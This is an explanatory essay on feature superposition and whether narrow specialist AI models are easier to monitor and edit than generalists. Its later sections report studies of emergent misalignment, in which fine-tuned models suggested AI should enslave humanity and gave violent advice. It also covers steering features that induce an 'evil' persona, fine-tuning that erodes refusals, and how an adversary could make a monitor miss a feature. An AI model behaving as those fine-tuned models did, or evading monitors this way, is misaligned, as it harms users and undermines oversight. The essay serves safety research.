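# Narrow Specialist Models and Generalists as a Safety Choice When Concepts Interfere Inside Neural Networks

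## How networks store concepts, and the safety argument for storing fewer

A narrow specialist model is an AI system that represents only what one domain needs, such as the syntax of a programming language or the chemistry of proteins. A generalist is a single model trained on broad data and used for many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers mostly choose between the two on cost and performance. Interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work internally, has added a possible safety reason for choosing a specialist. Neural networks appear to store more concepts than they can represent separately, so the concepts overlap. This makes it hard to read one concept in isolation or change it without affecting others. If so, a model with fewer concepts to store might be easier to inspect and correct.

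### Features, width and interference

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. The length of this list is the layer's width, m. We can picture the list as an arrow in m-dimensional space.

A feature is a concept or property of the input that the network represents, for example "this text is in French" or "this passage mentions a dog". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose there are d features. Feature 1 has a value f₁ (zero when the concept is absent) and a direction w₁, feature 2 has f₂ and w₂, and so on. The layer's activation vector is then the sum

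h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

This is a hypothesis about trained networks. It has a good deal of evidence behind it, but some cases don't fit it neatly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (September 2026), discusses language models that represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which take up a plane rather than a single direction. The field also has no settled definition of a feature, which is a bit of a problem for an argument about having fewer of them. Elhage and colleagues use a working definition of a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular.

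The simplest way to read feature 1 back out of h is to measure how far h points along w₁. If all the direction arrows have length one, the reading is

w₁·h = f₁ + (w₁·w₂)f₂ + (w₁·w₃)f₃ + …

The term f₁ is the signal. The terms after it are interference, which other features cause because their directions overlap with w₁. An interference term disappears if the two directions are perpendicular, since w₁·w₂ is then zero, or if the other feature is inactive on that input.

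A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. The number of almost-perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with m, but the network must also be able to recover the features' values. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its formal definition of superposition. A set of features is in superposition if every feature overlaps with at least one other in the set and a single readout recovers all of them to a chosen accuracy.

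Interference can also help. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in chunks of Wikipedia text. The network arranged related words so that the presence of "December" raised its estimate that "Christmas" was also present. Because the two words often appear together, this usually made the estimate more accurate. Harmful interference occurs between concepts that have little to do with each other.

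### Polysemantic neurons are a different matter

Interpretability researchers first noticed the problem in single neurons, the individual coordinates of a layer's activations. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition explains polysemantic neurons, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. However, polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, as a small example shows.

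In a layer with two neurons and two features, each feature can have its own neuron, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes the first neuron's value (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second's (f₁ + f₂)/√2, where f₁ and f₂ are the feature values. Both neurons are now polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one feature, but the features don't interfere because their directions are still perpendicular. Adding the two neurons' values and dividing by √2 gives exactly f₁, with no contribution from f₂.

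Neurons can become polysemantic without crowding, either through rotation or by chance. Shi and colleagues describe stylised experiments in which every feature could have had its own dimension, but random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training left them there. A count of polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence about superposition. Usage in the literature also blurs the distinction. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) point out that perpendicular features can leave neurons polysemantic, but then use "more monosemantic" as shorthand for "less superposition". The discussion below treats polysemanticity and superposition as separate concepts.

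### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case of superposition, which is small enough to check by hand. Two features are each on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, independently of each other. The layer has a single dimension, so it can store one number, which the features share with opposite signs: h = f₁ − f₂.

The network can read the features back with a ReLU, a standard function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h).

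| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Stored number h | Readings (1, 2) | Probability | With p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0.9025 |
| on | off | 1 | 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
| off | on | −1 | 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
| on | on | 0 | 0, 0 | p² | 0.0025 |

Only the last row goes wrong. When both features are on they cancel, and the stored number is the same as if both were off. The average squared error for each feature is therefore p². The usual score for a readout is R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout recovers: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. An on/off feature has variance p(1 − p), which gives

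R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.05 this is about 0.95, and at p = 0.01 about 0.99. The rarer the features, the better they share.

A linear readout, which can only rescale h and add a constant, does much worse. Its best guess for feature 1 is p + h/2. With p = 0.05, the guess is 0.55 when feature 1 is on alone, 0.05 when neither feature is on, and −0.45 when feature 2 is on alone, so feature 2 changes the guess even when feature 1 is off. The score is exactly 0.5 for every value of p, so making the features rarer does not help. A linear readout can therefore score low on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly.

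Is sharing worth it? The alternative is to give the whole dimension to feature 1 and drop feature 2, always reading it as off. That costs an error of p. Sharing costs p² for each feature, or 2p² in total, which is smaller whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05 the comparison is 0.005 against 0.05, a factor of ten. (The dropped feature gets a slightly unfair deal here, as Shi and colleagues note: guessing its average instead of zero would bring the error down to p(1 − p). With the ReLU readout unchanged, that moves the break-even point from one half to one third and barely matters for rare features.)

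The same trick works with three features in two dimensions, with their arrows 120 degrees apart. When one feature is on, the other two get negative readings and the ReLU removes them, so recovery is exact. When all three are on equally, the arrows cancel and the layer holds only zeros, as it does for an empty input, so no readout can tell the two cases apart. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes the general argument for layers of any width. It starts with m perpendicular features and adds one more, pointing opposite to one of them. For rare, independent features, the gain is proportional to p and the added error to p², so a layer without superposition is never the best arrangement.

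The features' independence matters because if two features were usually on together, the bottom row of the table would be the common case, and opposite signs would be a very poor way to store them.

### Why training produces superposition

Sharing would be efficient, but that does not show that training produces it. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated that it does, in the first toy-model account of superposition. The underlying idea is older. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on extracting features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces it to work by Arora and colleagues and by Goh on embeddings. Elhage and colleagues point to compressed sensing, which recovers signals with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements.

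Their experiment trains a small network to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list with a ReLU. The researchers control how important each feature is and how often it is absent. With five features and two dimensions, what the network stores depends heavily on how rare the features are. When all the features are usually present, it stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two opposite pairs like the one in the table. At 90%, it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

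The pattern arises because representing another feature lowers the error on that feature but raises the error on the features it overlaps with. In a purely linear network, the added error always outweighs the reduction once the dimensions run out. With a ReLU, negative interference on an inactive feature causes no error, and a negative offset can remove small positive interference too. Networks tend to switch abruptly from one arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, and found that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They suggest that an ordinary trained network is a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

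They were cautious about applying this to real networks, and some of that caution is still warranted. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. A language model represents more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) in at most a few thousand dimensions. Counting each token as a feature, Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all of them, meaning that the tokens were represented and their representations overlapped. They measured this at the final layer, which turns activations into predictions. Superposition is harder to measure in the middle of the network, where abstract concepts such as deception are presumably represented, because nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

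### How overlap gets in the way

Researchers have several tools for working with features. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one named concept in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent those activations using a few active units from a large dictionary, in the hope that each unit is one feature. Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding to its activations along a chosen direction, or holding them at a fixed value along it. Knowledge editing alters a specific fact by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Unlearning is a related but less precise method that removes a capability or a body of knowledge.

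Overlap can interfere with each of these, as the two-feature example shows. Suppose feature 2 is on, so h = −1, and someone adds 1 to steer towards feature 1. The stored number becomes 0, so feature 1 still reads as off, and feature 2 now does too. In general, adding an amount a along w₁ changes the reading of feature 2 by a(w₁·w₂). A simple weight edit that makes a layer respond to feature 1 by measuring w₁·h has the same problem, because the layer will also respond, more weakly, to every active feature whose direction overlaps with w₁.

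A monitor often has to give only a yes or no answer. The linear readout in the example scored only 0.5, but applying a threshold to it gets three of the four rows right. It misses feature 1 only when feature 2 is also on, which is rare for ordinary inputs, with probability p². However, an adversary who can switch on feature 2 can cause the miss deliberately. Elhage and colleagues warn of a less contrived problem. If a monitor flags activations that resemble known examples of deception, superposition can make activations for unrelated concepts resemble them too.

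Elhage and colleagues worry more about features that nobody thought to look for. A complete list of a model's features would help in arguing that the model will never do a certain thing. If each neuron represents one feature, the neurons provide that list, but with superposition, researchers first have to find the directions that represent features, without knowing how many there are. Elhage and colleagues suggest three approaches: build models without superposition, find the overlapping directions after training (researchers now use sparse autoencoders for this), or combine the two by building models whose features are easier to untangle.

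### The argument in four premises

One way to build a model whose concepts overlap less is to have it store fewer of them, instead of penalising overlap in a generalist model. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) make a broader safety case for narrow systems, suggesting that they may have fewer dangerous capabilities and may be easier to understand mechanistically or to verify.

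It is worth keeping two of those benefits apart. A model that never learned how to culture a pathogen cannot teach anyone to do it, and this would be true if superposition did not exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence in this spirit, as ways to avoid hazardous capabilities. The interference argument concerns whatever the model does still know, and claims that people will find it easier to see and to change. Laid out in steps, it runs:

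1. A system that tracks fewer concepts has less interference.
2. Less interference makes the system easier to edit, monitor and steer.
3. Such a system can do useful work at an acceptable capability cost, meaning the performance, data or compute that its builders give up to get it.
4. The benefit survives when people combine narrow parts into larger systems and deploy them.

With the same number of dimensions, storing fewer concepts should reduce interference, because features have to overlap only when they outnumber dimensions. But a specialist is usually also a smaller model, and reducing features and dimensions together may leave the features about as crowded as before. Specialisation also changes how often concepts occur. A legal term that is very rare in web text may appear on every page of a contract corpus, and in the toy models rare features are more likely to share dimensions. That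 should favour the specialist, unless its domain has many rare concepts of its own.

The mechanisms in the previous section support the claim that less interference makes a model easier to control, but interference may not be the main obstacle. The rotated layer has no interference, yet a person still couldn't understand it by reading its neurons one at a time. A probe can also find a concept that the model never uses, in which case a clean reading is weak evidence about the model's behaviour.

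Superposition exists because it is useful, so removing it can make a model perform worse. Elhage and colleagues could remove it from their toy models with a simple penalty on activations, but this increased error, and they expected the loss of performance in a real language model to be large. A narrow model might avoid this loss by dropping only the concepts it does not need. However, Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent systems in any particular domain are currently general ones, and they think the prospects for narrow models depend on what general ability consists of. If it is a large collection of separate, task-specific mechanisms, it should be possible to extract the relevant ones, but if it comes from a single unified algorithm, a specialist as strong as a generalist may be hard to build.

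Elhage and colleagues noticed that their toy models often give perpendicular directions to features that occur together, which suggests that a model might be easy to understand on a narrow enough range of inputs. They doubted that this was enough for safety, because safety claims have to hold on the full range of inputs and outside it. The same objection applies to a narrow model once users send it inputs its designers did not expect. Several narrow models working together may also recover much of the breadth that their builders removed from each one.

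### Four designs

Designers can limit or divide what a system represents to very different degrees, and four designs cover most of the range.

- A monolithic generalist is one broadly trained model, in the simplest case a dense one that uses all its parameters on every input, with everything it knows sharing the same activations.
- A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, known as experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.
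- A modular model comes out of training with parts that developers can use, remove or replace separately.
- A composite system consists of several separately trained models and tools that work together through messages or program calls.

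## What counts as a narrow system

People call an AI system narrow for at least four reasons. Its training data may come from a single domain, or its network may represent only the concepts needed for one domain. It may also be a generalist fine-tuned for one kind of task, or a generalist whose operator restricts it to one use. A system can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in the others, and the interference argument applies only to systems that are narrow in the concepts they represent. Restricting a chatbot to customer-service questions, for example, does not change how many features its network represents or how many dimensions it has to represent them.

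### Data, concepts, behaviour and permission

Narrowness in training data is the easiest kind to check, because a developer can look through the data. It is also the best available evidence that a model's concepts are narrow, since a network trained on nothing about chess is unlikely to represent the rules of chess. This evidence is imperfect, because public code is full of comments, documentation and sample data in ordinary language, and a model trained only on code will pick up some of what programmers write about. Developers can also train a generalist on broad data and then try to extract a narrow model from it.

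Narrowness in concepts is much harder to establish without a list of the network's features. If a probe trained to detect a concept fails to find it, the network may still represent that concept in a form the probe cannot detect. In practice, claims that a model lacks a concept rest mostly on its training data.

Narrow behaviour usually comes from fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Michaud and colleagues observe that most of today's domain-specific models are fine-tuned general models. Such a model may behave like a specialist, but fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make it forget anything. Their example is the coding assistant, which has a large amount of knowledge that no programming job requires.

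El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) use the narrow permission sense in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks, and specialised if it offers only a few services, preferably well-specified ones. They prefer this to counting purposes, which is ambiguous. For example, the purpose of a language model that translates posts on a social network could be social media, translation, or predicting the next token. Their definition does not depend on what is inside the system, so a recommendation system with trillions of parameters is specialised if it offers only recommendations.

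### Four hard cases

Here is how the four senses apply to some systems that people commonly describe as narrow.

| System | Training data | Concepts represented | Behaviour | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Narrow | One subject, but perhaps a great many | Narrow | Narrow |
| Driving system trained on driving data | Narrow | One task, but fairly broad | Narrow | Narrow |
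| Coding assistant fine-tuned from a generalist | Broad, then narrow | Broad | Narrow on ordinary requests | Depends on the product |
| Generalist allowed only one tool | Broad | Broad | Broad | Narrow |

A protein-structure model such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, is the clearest specialist of the four. But a narrow subject can contain many concepts. Shi and colleagues discuss a study by Kendiukhov of two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Sparse autoencoders recovered 82,525 candidate features from one model and 24,527 from the other. Nearly all of them were absent from the leading perpendicular directions found by a standard decomposition of the activations, and Kendiukhov took this as evidence of superposition. The researcher chooses how large a dictionary to train, so the counts don't measure how many concepts the models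 represent. Still, they make it hard to assume that a biology specialist has more than enough room for its concepts.

Michaud and colleagues use driving as an example of a domain where developers can train a specialist without a broad body of text. Driving is one task, but it involves a rather wide range of concepts, because a car has to cope with cyclists, roadworks, ambulances and a police officer waving traffic through a red light. If the developer starts from a general model of images and language, the system belongs in the same category as the coding assistant.

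A generalist with one tool is the easiest system to misclassify as narrow. If a company connects a general chatbot only to a calendar, this limits the damage the chatbot can do, which may be very valuable. But the model keeps all its original features, and they still overlap, so interference will affect probes and edits just as it did before.

### The wider case for specialisation

Most arguments for specialised AI don't involve interference. El-Mhamdi and colleagues draw theirs from computer security, engineering, economics and the sociology of work. They complain that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, and compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on a patient's eye.

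Their security argument starts with model size. One standard way to protect the privacy of training data is to add noise to every parameter update, so a model with more parameters needs more noise. Size also helps an attacker who slips malicious examples into the training data. The usual defence is to discard outliers, but legitimate examples scatter widely in a high-dimensional space, so malicious ones can go undetected. Long inputs give more room for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Generality also requires varied data from across the web, which is harder to clean.

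These arguments are reasonable, but they don't fit the definition very well. They support using small models and clean data, whereas the definition depends on how many services a model offers. A trillion-parameter model that offers a single service is specialised under this definition, but it still has all the vulnerabilities of a model that size.

The engineering argument fits better. Engineers divide a complex system into modules, describe precisely what each one should do, and test each separately. They can then apply the principle of least privilege, which gives a module only the access it needs. An AI model that doesn't need the internet or the file system should not have access to either, which limits the damage if it fails or someone hacks it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point to SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of any file. Because it does one exactly defined thing,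 researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades.

They also admit that many useful tasks cannot be defined exactly. Nobody can fully specify a good translation or a fair recommendation, so nobody can prove that a model produces one. For such tasks they suggest specifying who decides and by what procedure, much as a constitution specifies how to change the law without saying what the law should be.

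The most interesting objection that El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider is Stein's paradox. When someone estimates three or more quantities, even unrelated ones, a method that pools the data can have a lower total expected error than separate estimates, whatever the true values are. This seems to favor generalists. They reply that the argument ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. Another reply is that the guarantee covers only the total error. Pooling can make the estimate of any one quantity worse, so the guarantee doesn't help someone who needs only that one.

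Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, argued in *The New York Times* in 2025 that AlphaFold and Waymo's driverless cars won't deceive their operators or try blackmail, as generative AI has done in studies, because "their operating parameters are much narrower" (quoted in Goforth, 2025, *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*). This is surely right about AlphaFold, which outputs the positions of atoms and has no means of threatening anyone. But it doesn't apply to every system that people call narrow, because a language model that users can reach only through a restrictive menu still has whatever ability to deceive it had before.

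Michaud and colleagues add a consideration about autonomy. Operating independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, so a collection of narrow tools might be less likely to escape human control than one broad agent. (Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as a set of bounded services rests on a similar thought.)

The grounds separate fairly cleanly once each is matched with the kind of narrowness it needs:

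| Claimed benefit | What has to be narrow | Depends on interference? |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities outside the domain | Concepts | No |
| Less exposure to poisoned or private data | Training data, and model size | No |
| Less damage when a component fails | Permitted use | No |
| Easier to verify against a specification | The task | Only if the verifier inspects the network's internals |
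| Easier to read, edit and steer | Concepts, relative to width | Yes |

Someone who accepts every row except the last could still have good reasons to prefer specialists. If least privilege or clean data works, that isn't evidence about superposition.

### Insecure code and its side effects

Most specialists are made by fine-tuning, so it matters whether narrow fine-tuning has narrow effects. The best-known evidence that the effects may be broader comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with a reply whose code had a security vulnerability.

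The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. These rates come from Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a Japanese-language summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026. When asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice on other questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's English press release, it also occurred in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba Cloud model that already specialises in code.

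Later experiments show that code is not essential. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of between 7 and 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Between 17% and 35% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% (one answer in 240) after fine-tuning on good answers from the same domains.

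The last figure matters for an ordinary coding assistant, because its developers train it on code they hope is correct. Emergent misalignment results from bad narrow data, so we shouldn't expect the same rates from every fine-tuned model. The rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual handful of questions with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. It excluded items from the fine-tuning domain and compared each model with a control trained on the same prompts with good answers. Across eight models and thirteen datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways, so a figure like 20% is of little use for predicting what a given model will do. The controls stayed near zero, which means the effect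 holds up under a more careful test.

### Overlap as an explanation

In 2026 Minegishi and colleagues proposed an explanation, based on superposition, for why fine-tuning a model on bad code can lead it to talk of enslaving people. In their account, which Shi and colleagues summarise, fine-tuning strengthens the features that help with the training task. If the directions of those features overlap with the directions of harmful features, fine-tuning strengthens the harmful features too.

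The arithmetic is the same as for steering. If the directions for insecure code and malicious advice overlap by 0.1, a shift of 5 along the first raises the reading of the second by 0.5, even if no training example contained malicious advice.

This makes a testable prediction: datasets that cause emergent misalignment should activate features closer to harmful ones than datasets that don't. Minegishi and colleagues found this pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and in OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. They also tried using it as a filter. Starting from a mixture of secure and insecure code, they removed the half of the examples closest to toxic features and fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on the rest. The number of misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a bigger improvement than they got by removing the same number at random. A language model asked to pick out the bad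 examples did about as well, however, and 57 misaligned answers is still a lot. (Without the total number of answers, which the description of the evaluation omits, there is no way to turn these counts into rates.)

How much this helps the case for narrow models depends on why the directions overlap. The network may have run out of dimensions and had to put insecure code near an arbitrary concept, which happened to be malice. If this kind of crowding is the cause, a model with fewer concepts for its width could avoid the problem. The two concepts may instead be close because they are related. People who deliberately write vulnerable code often mean harm, and networks tend to place concepts that occur together in related directions, as the word-compression experiment with "December" and "Christmas" showed. Extra width would not remove this kind of overlap, because it is useful to the network.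 We cannot tell which explanation is right by measuring the distance between two features, and only crowding supports the interference argument.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a result compatible with either reading. They compared a model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts with its activations on unrelated test prompts, before and after fine-tuning. The more the two sets overlapped at the final prompt token before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. However, this overlap is between whole prompts, which can resemble each other for many reasons.

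### Rival explanations

The main alternative is that fine-tuning makes the model act as a character. Language models learn from a great deal of text by and about unpleasant people, so they can imitate such people, and training on bad answers may teach the model that it is playing one. Wang and colleagues looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o. From 2.1 million candidate features, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each. Ten strongly affected misalignment. Adding the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better.

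Vetter and colleagues repeated this on open models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature, which responds to attempts to bring out an "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, well above any rate they got from fine-tuning. About one in five of the features they selected could induce misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did.

The two explanations are compatible, since training on insecure code may activate a harmful character because their features overlap. But the character explanation can also work without any overlap between unrelated features, if the model infers what sort of author would write insecure code. Steering experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they activate the harmful feature directly, so they don't test how insecure code activates it.

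Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on them did. This counts against a simple version of the overlap explanation, in which closeness to harmful features is enough to cause misalignment. Perhaps the format makes the difference. Zhang and colleagues did get misalignment from human-written chemistry answers on a question-and-answer site, and the most downvoted answers had a larger effect than the most upvoted ones.

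The fact that the upvoted answers had any effect is easier to explain if fine-tuning damages the model's earlier safety training than if harmful content is the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the insecure-code result to such damage. Harmless data can cause it too. For instance, models fine-tuned on mathematics problems can become more willing to comply with dangerous requests. Complying with such requests is a different failure from volunteering malicious advice, so a model can pass Vetter and colleagues' eight questions and still have weaker safeguards than before.

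*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of this damage. Safety behaviour appears to depend on a small set of directions in the space of the model's weights. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training on an unrelated task misses these directions at first, but the curvature of the training objective then bends the path towards them. Movement along them grows with the square of training time t, and the harm grows with the square of that movement, so the harm grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. Doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by sixteen. The proof concerns overlap between weight changes and does not require features to share dimensions.

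*When Safety Routing Breaks*, another 2026 paper, reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the late layers that turn it into a refusal. If so, a probe might correctly detect that the model represents a request as dangerous, even though the model goes on to fulfil it.

Damage to safety training cannot fully explain emergent misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad answers made a version of GPT-4o with no safety training about as misaligned as it made the standard version. It is also unclear how stable the phenomenon is. Wang and colleagues could undo the effect of insecure code with 200 harmless examples, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments came largely from differences in answer length. With lengths matched, models could go through repeated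 cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also found little evidence of a stable internal signature.

Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as contested. They point out that each explanation has support from a different combination of models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against each other. Some of this uncertainty may not matter for the choice between specialists and generalists. Whether the harmful features overlap with insecure code or belong to a character, they were in the generalist before fine-tuning began. A model that had learned only about code might write insecure programs, but it would have no concept of enslaving humanity for fine-tuning to bring out. That is an advantage of having fewer concepts, but, as with the model that never learned to culture a pathogen, it does not depend on interference.

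### Specialists that are dangerous in their own domain

Narrowness doesn't protect against dangers that lie inside a system's domain. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems might reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is plausible for a driving system or a coding model, but a narrow biology model still concentrates on biology. Some toxins are proteins, and they fold and bind by the same principles as protein medicines. A developer can leave particular organisms or molecules out of the training data, but can't remove everything relevant to harm without removing much of what makes the model useful.

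Narrow permissions don't guarantee safety either. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that a module with very limited access may still be very dangerous if people or other programs act on its output without checking it. Their examples are a language model that answers emails, which an attacker can use to spread a self-copying message, and a recommendation algorithm that amplifies hate speech even though it only suggests things to look at.

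Having fewer concepts can even remove a safeguard. A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request partly because it represents what the request is for, and researchers can look for that representation with a probe. A model that represents only molecules does not represent a user's purpose, so it cannot refuse on those grounds, and a monitor reading its activations cannot detect that purpose. Developers have to add protection elsewhere, such as by controlling who may use the model and checking its outputs.

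A well-studied domain doesn't guarantee that people will understand the specialist, either. In Kendiukhov's single-cell models, between 29% and 59% of the recovered features matched entries in biological databases, according to Shi and colleagues. Most generalists have no comparably good reference to check features against. But when Kendiukhov compared the features with experiments that suppress individual genes, only 3 of 48 transcription factors (proteins that turn other genes up or down) produced a response specific to their known targets. Many of the features had sensible biological names, but those names were little evidence of whether the model had learned how the genes regulate one another.

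## Whether fewer concepts means less interference

Geometry settles part of the first premise, that a system tracking fewer concepts has less interference. When d features share m dimensions, with m less than d, their directions must overlap by some minimum amount that depends on d and m.

### The minimum overlap

Take d directions of length one in m dimensions, with d larger than m, and add up the squared overlap (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over every ordered pair of different features. Shi and colleagues review a classical result that this total is always at least

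d(d − m)/m.

The proof uses a d-by-d matrix of all the overlaps, with wᵢ·wⱼ in row i and column j. Every diagonal entry is 1, because each direction has length one, so the diagonal adds up to d. The eigenvalues also add up to d, because their sum always equals the diagonal sum. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in an m-dimensional space. If m numbers add up to d, the sum of their squares is smallest when each equals d/m, which gives d²/m. Because the matrix is symmetric, the squares of all its entries add up to the same total as the squares of its eigenvalues, so that total is at least d²/m. The diagonal entries contribute d to it, so the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to at least d²/m − d, which is d(d − m)/m.

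Some small arrangements reach this minimum exactly. Three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise overlaps of −½. Squaring these and summing over the six ordered pairs gives 6 × ¼ = 1.5, which matches the formula's 3 × ½ = 1.5. Five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions also reach their minimum, which is 7.5.

Dividing the total by the number of ordered pairs, d(d − 1), gives an average squared overlap of at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average, so at least one pair of features must overlap by

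√((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

or more. This is the Welch bound. When d is much larger than m, it is close to 1/√m, and the number of features hardly matters any more.

### One generalist and four specialists

The following comparison is an original calculation with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. It assumes that the directions overlap as little as the bound allows. We read one feature by measuring the activations along its direction, while k other features are active. Each active feature has the value +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The interference then averages to zero, but its average square is

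k(d − m)/(m(d − 1)) ≈ (k/m)(1 − m/d).

The table uses k = 10. The typical size of the interference is the square root of its average square, which can be compared with a signal of size 1. The last column uses the usual approximation, given in *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), that a language model with ℓ layers of width m has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so at equal depth the number of parameters grows with the square of the width.

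| Model | Features d | Width m | Average squared interference | Typical size | Parameters at equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Specialist, width cut in proportion | 1,000 | 100 | 0.090 | 0.30 | 1% |
| Specialist, a tenth of the parameters | 1,000 | 316 | 0.022 | 0.15 | 10% |
| Specialist, just over half the width | 1,000 | 527 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 28% |
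| Specialist, full width | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A specialist with a tenth of the generalist's features and a tenth of its width has ten times the generalist's interference. It needs about 527 dimensions to match the generalist, and one dimension per feature to eliminate interference. So the first premise is true if the width stays fixed, but false if the developer shrinks the width in proportion to the number of features.

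Ten of the 100-dimensional specialists would together store as many features as the generalist in as many dimensions, but with only a tenth of its parameters, which makes the comparison a little unfair to them. Ten of the 316-dimensional specialists would have as many parameters as the generalist, but the interference in each is still 2.4 times as high as in the generalist.

These differences can greatly affect how many false alarms a monitor produces. Suppose the overlaps are all the same size and a monitor flags a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. In the generalist, each active feature shifts the reading by 0.03, so ten of them can't shift it by more than 0.3, and there are no false alarms. In the 100-dimensional specialist, each shift is about 0.095, so an absent feature looks present if at least eight of the ten shifts are positive. This happens about 5% of the time, so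 990 absent features produce roughly 54 false alarms per input.

The least secure assumption is that both models have the same number of active features, k. A specialist reading a Python file might have fewer than a generalist reading the same file, because it has no features for the author's tone or nationality. But k would have to fall from ten to one for the 100-dimensional specialist to match the generalist.

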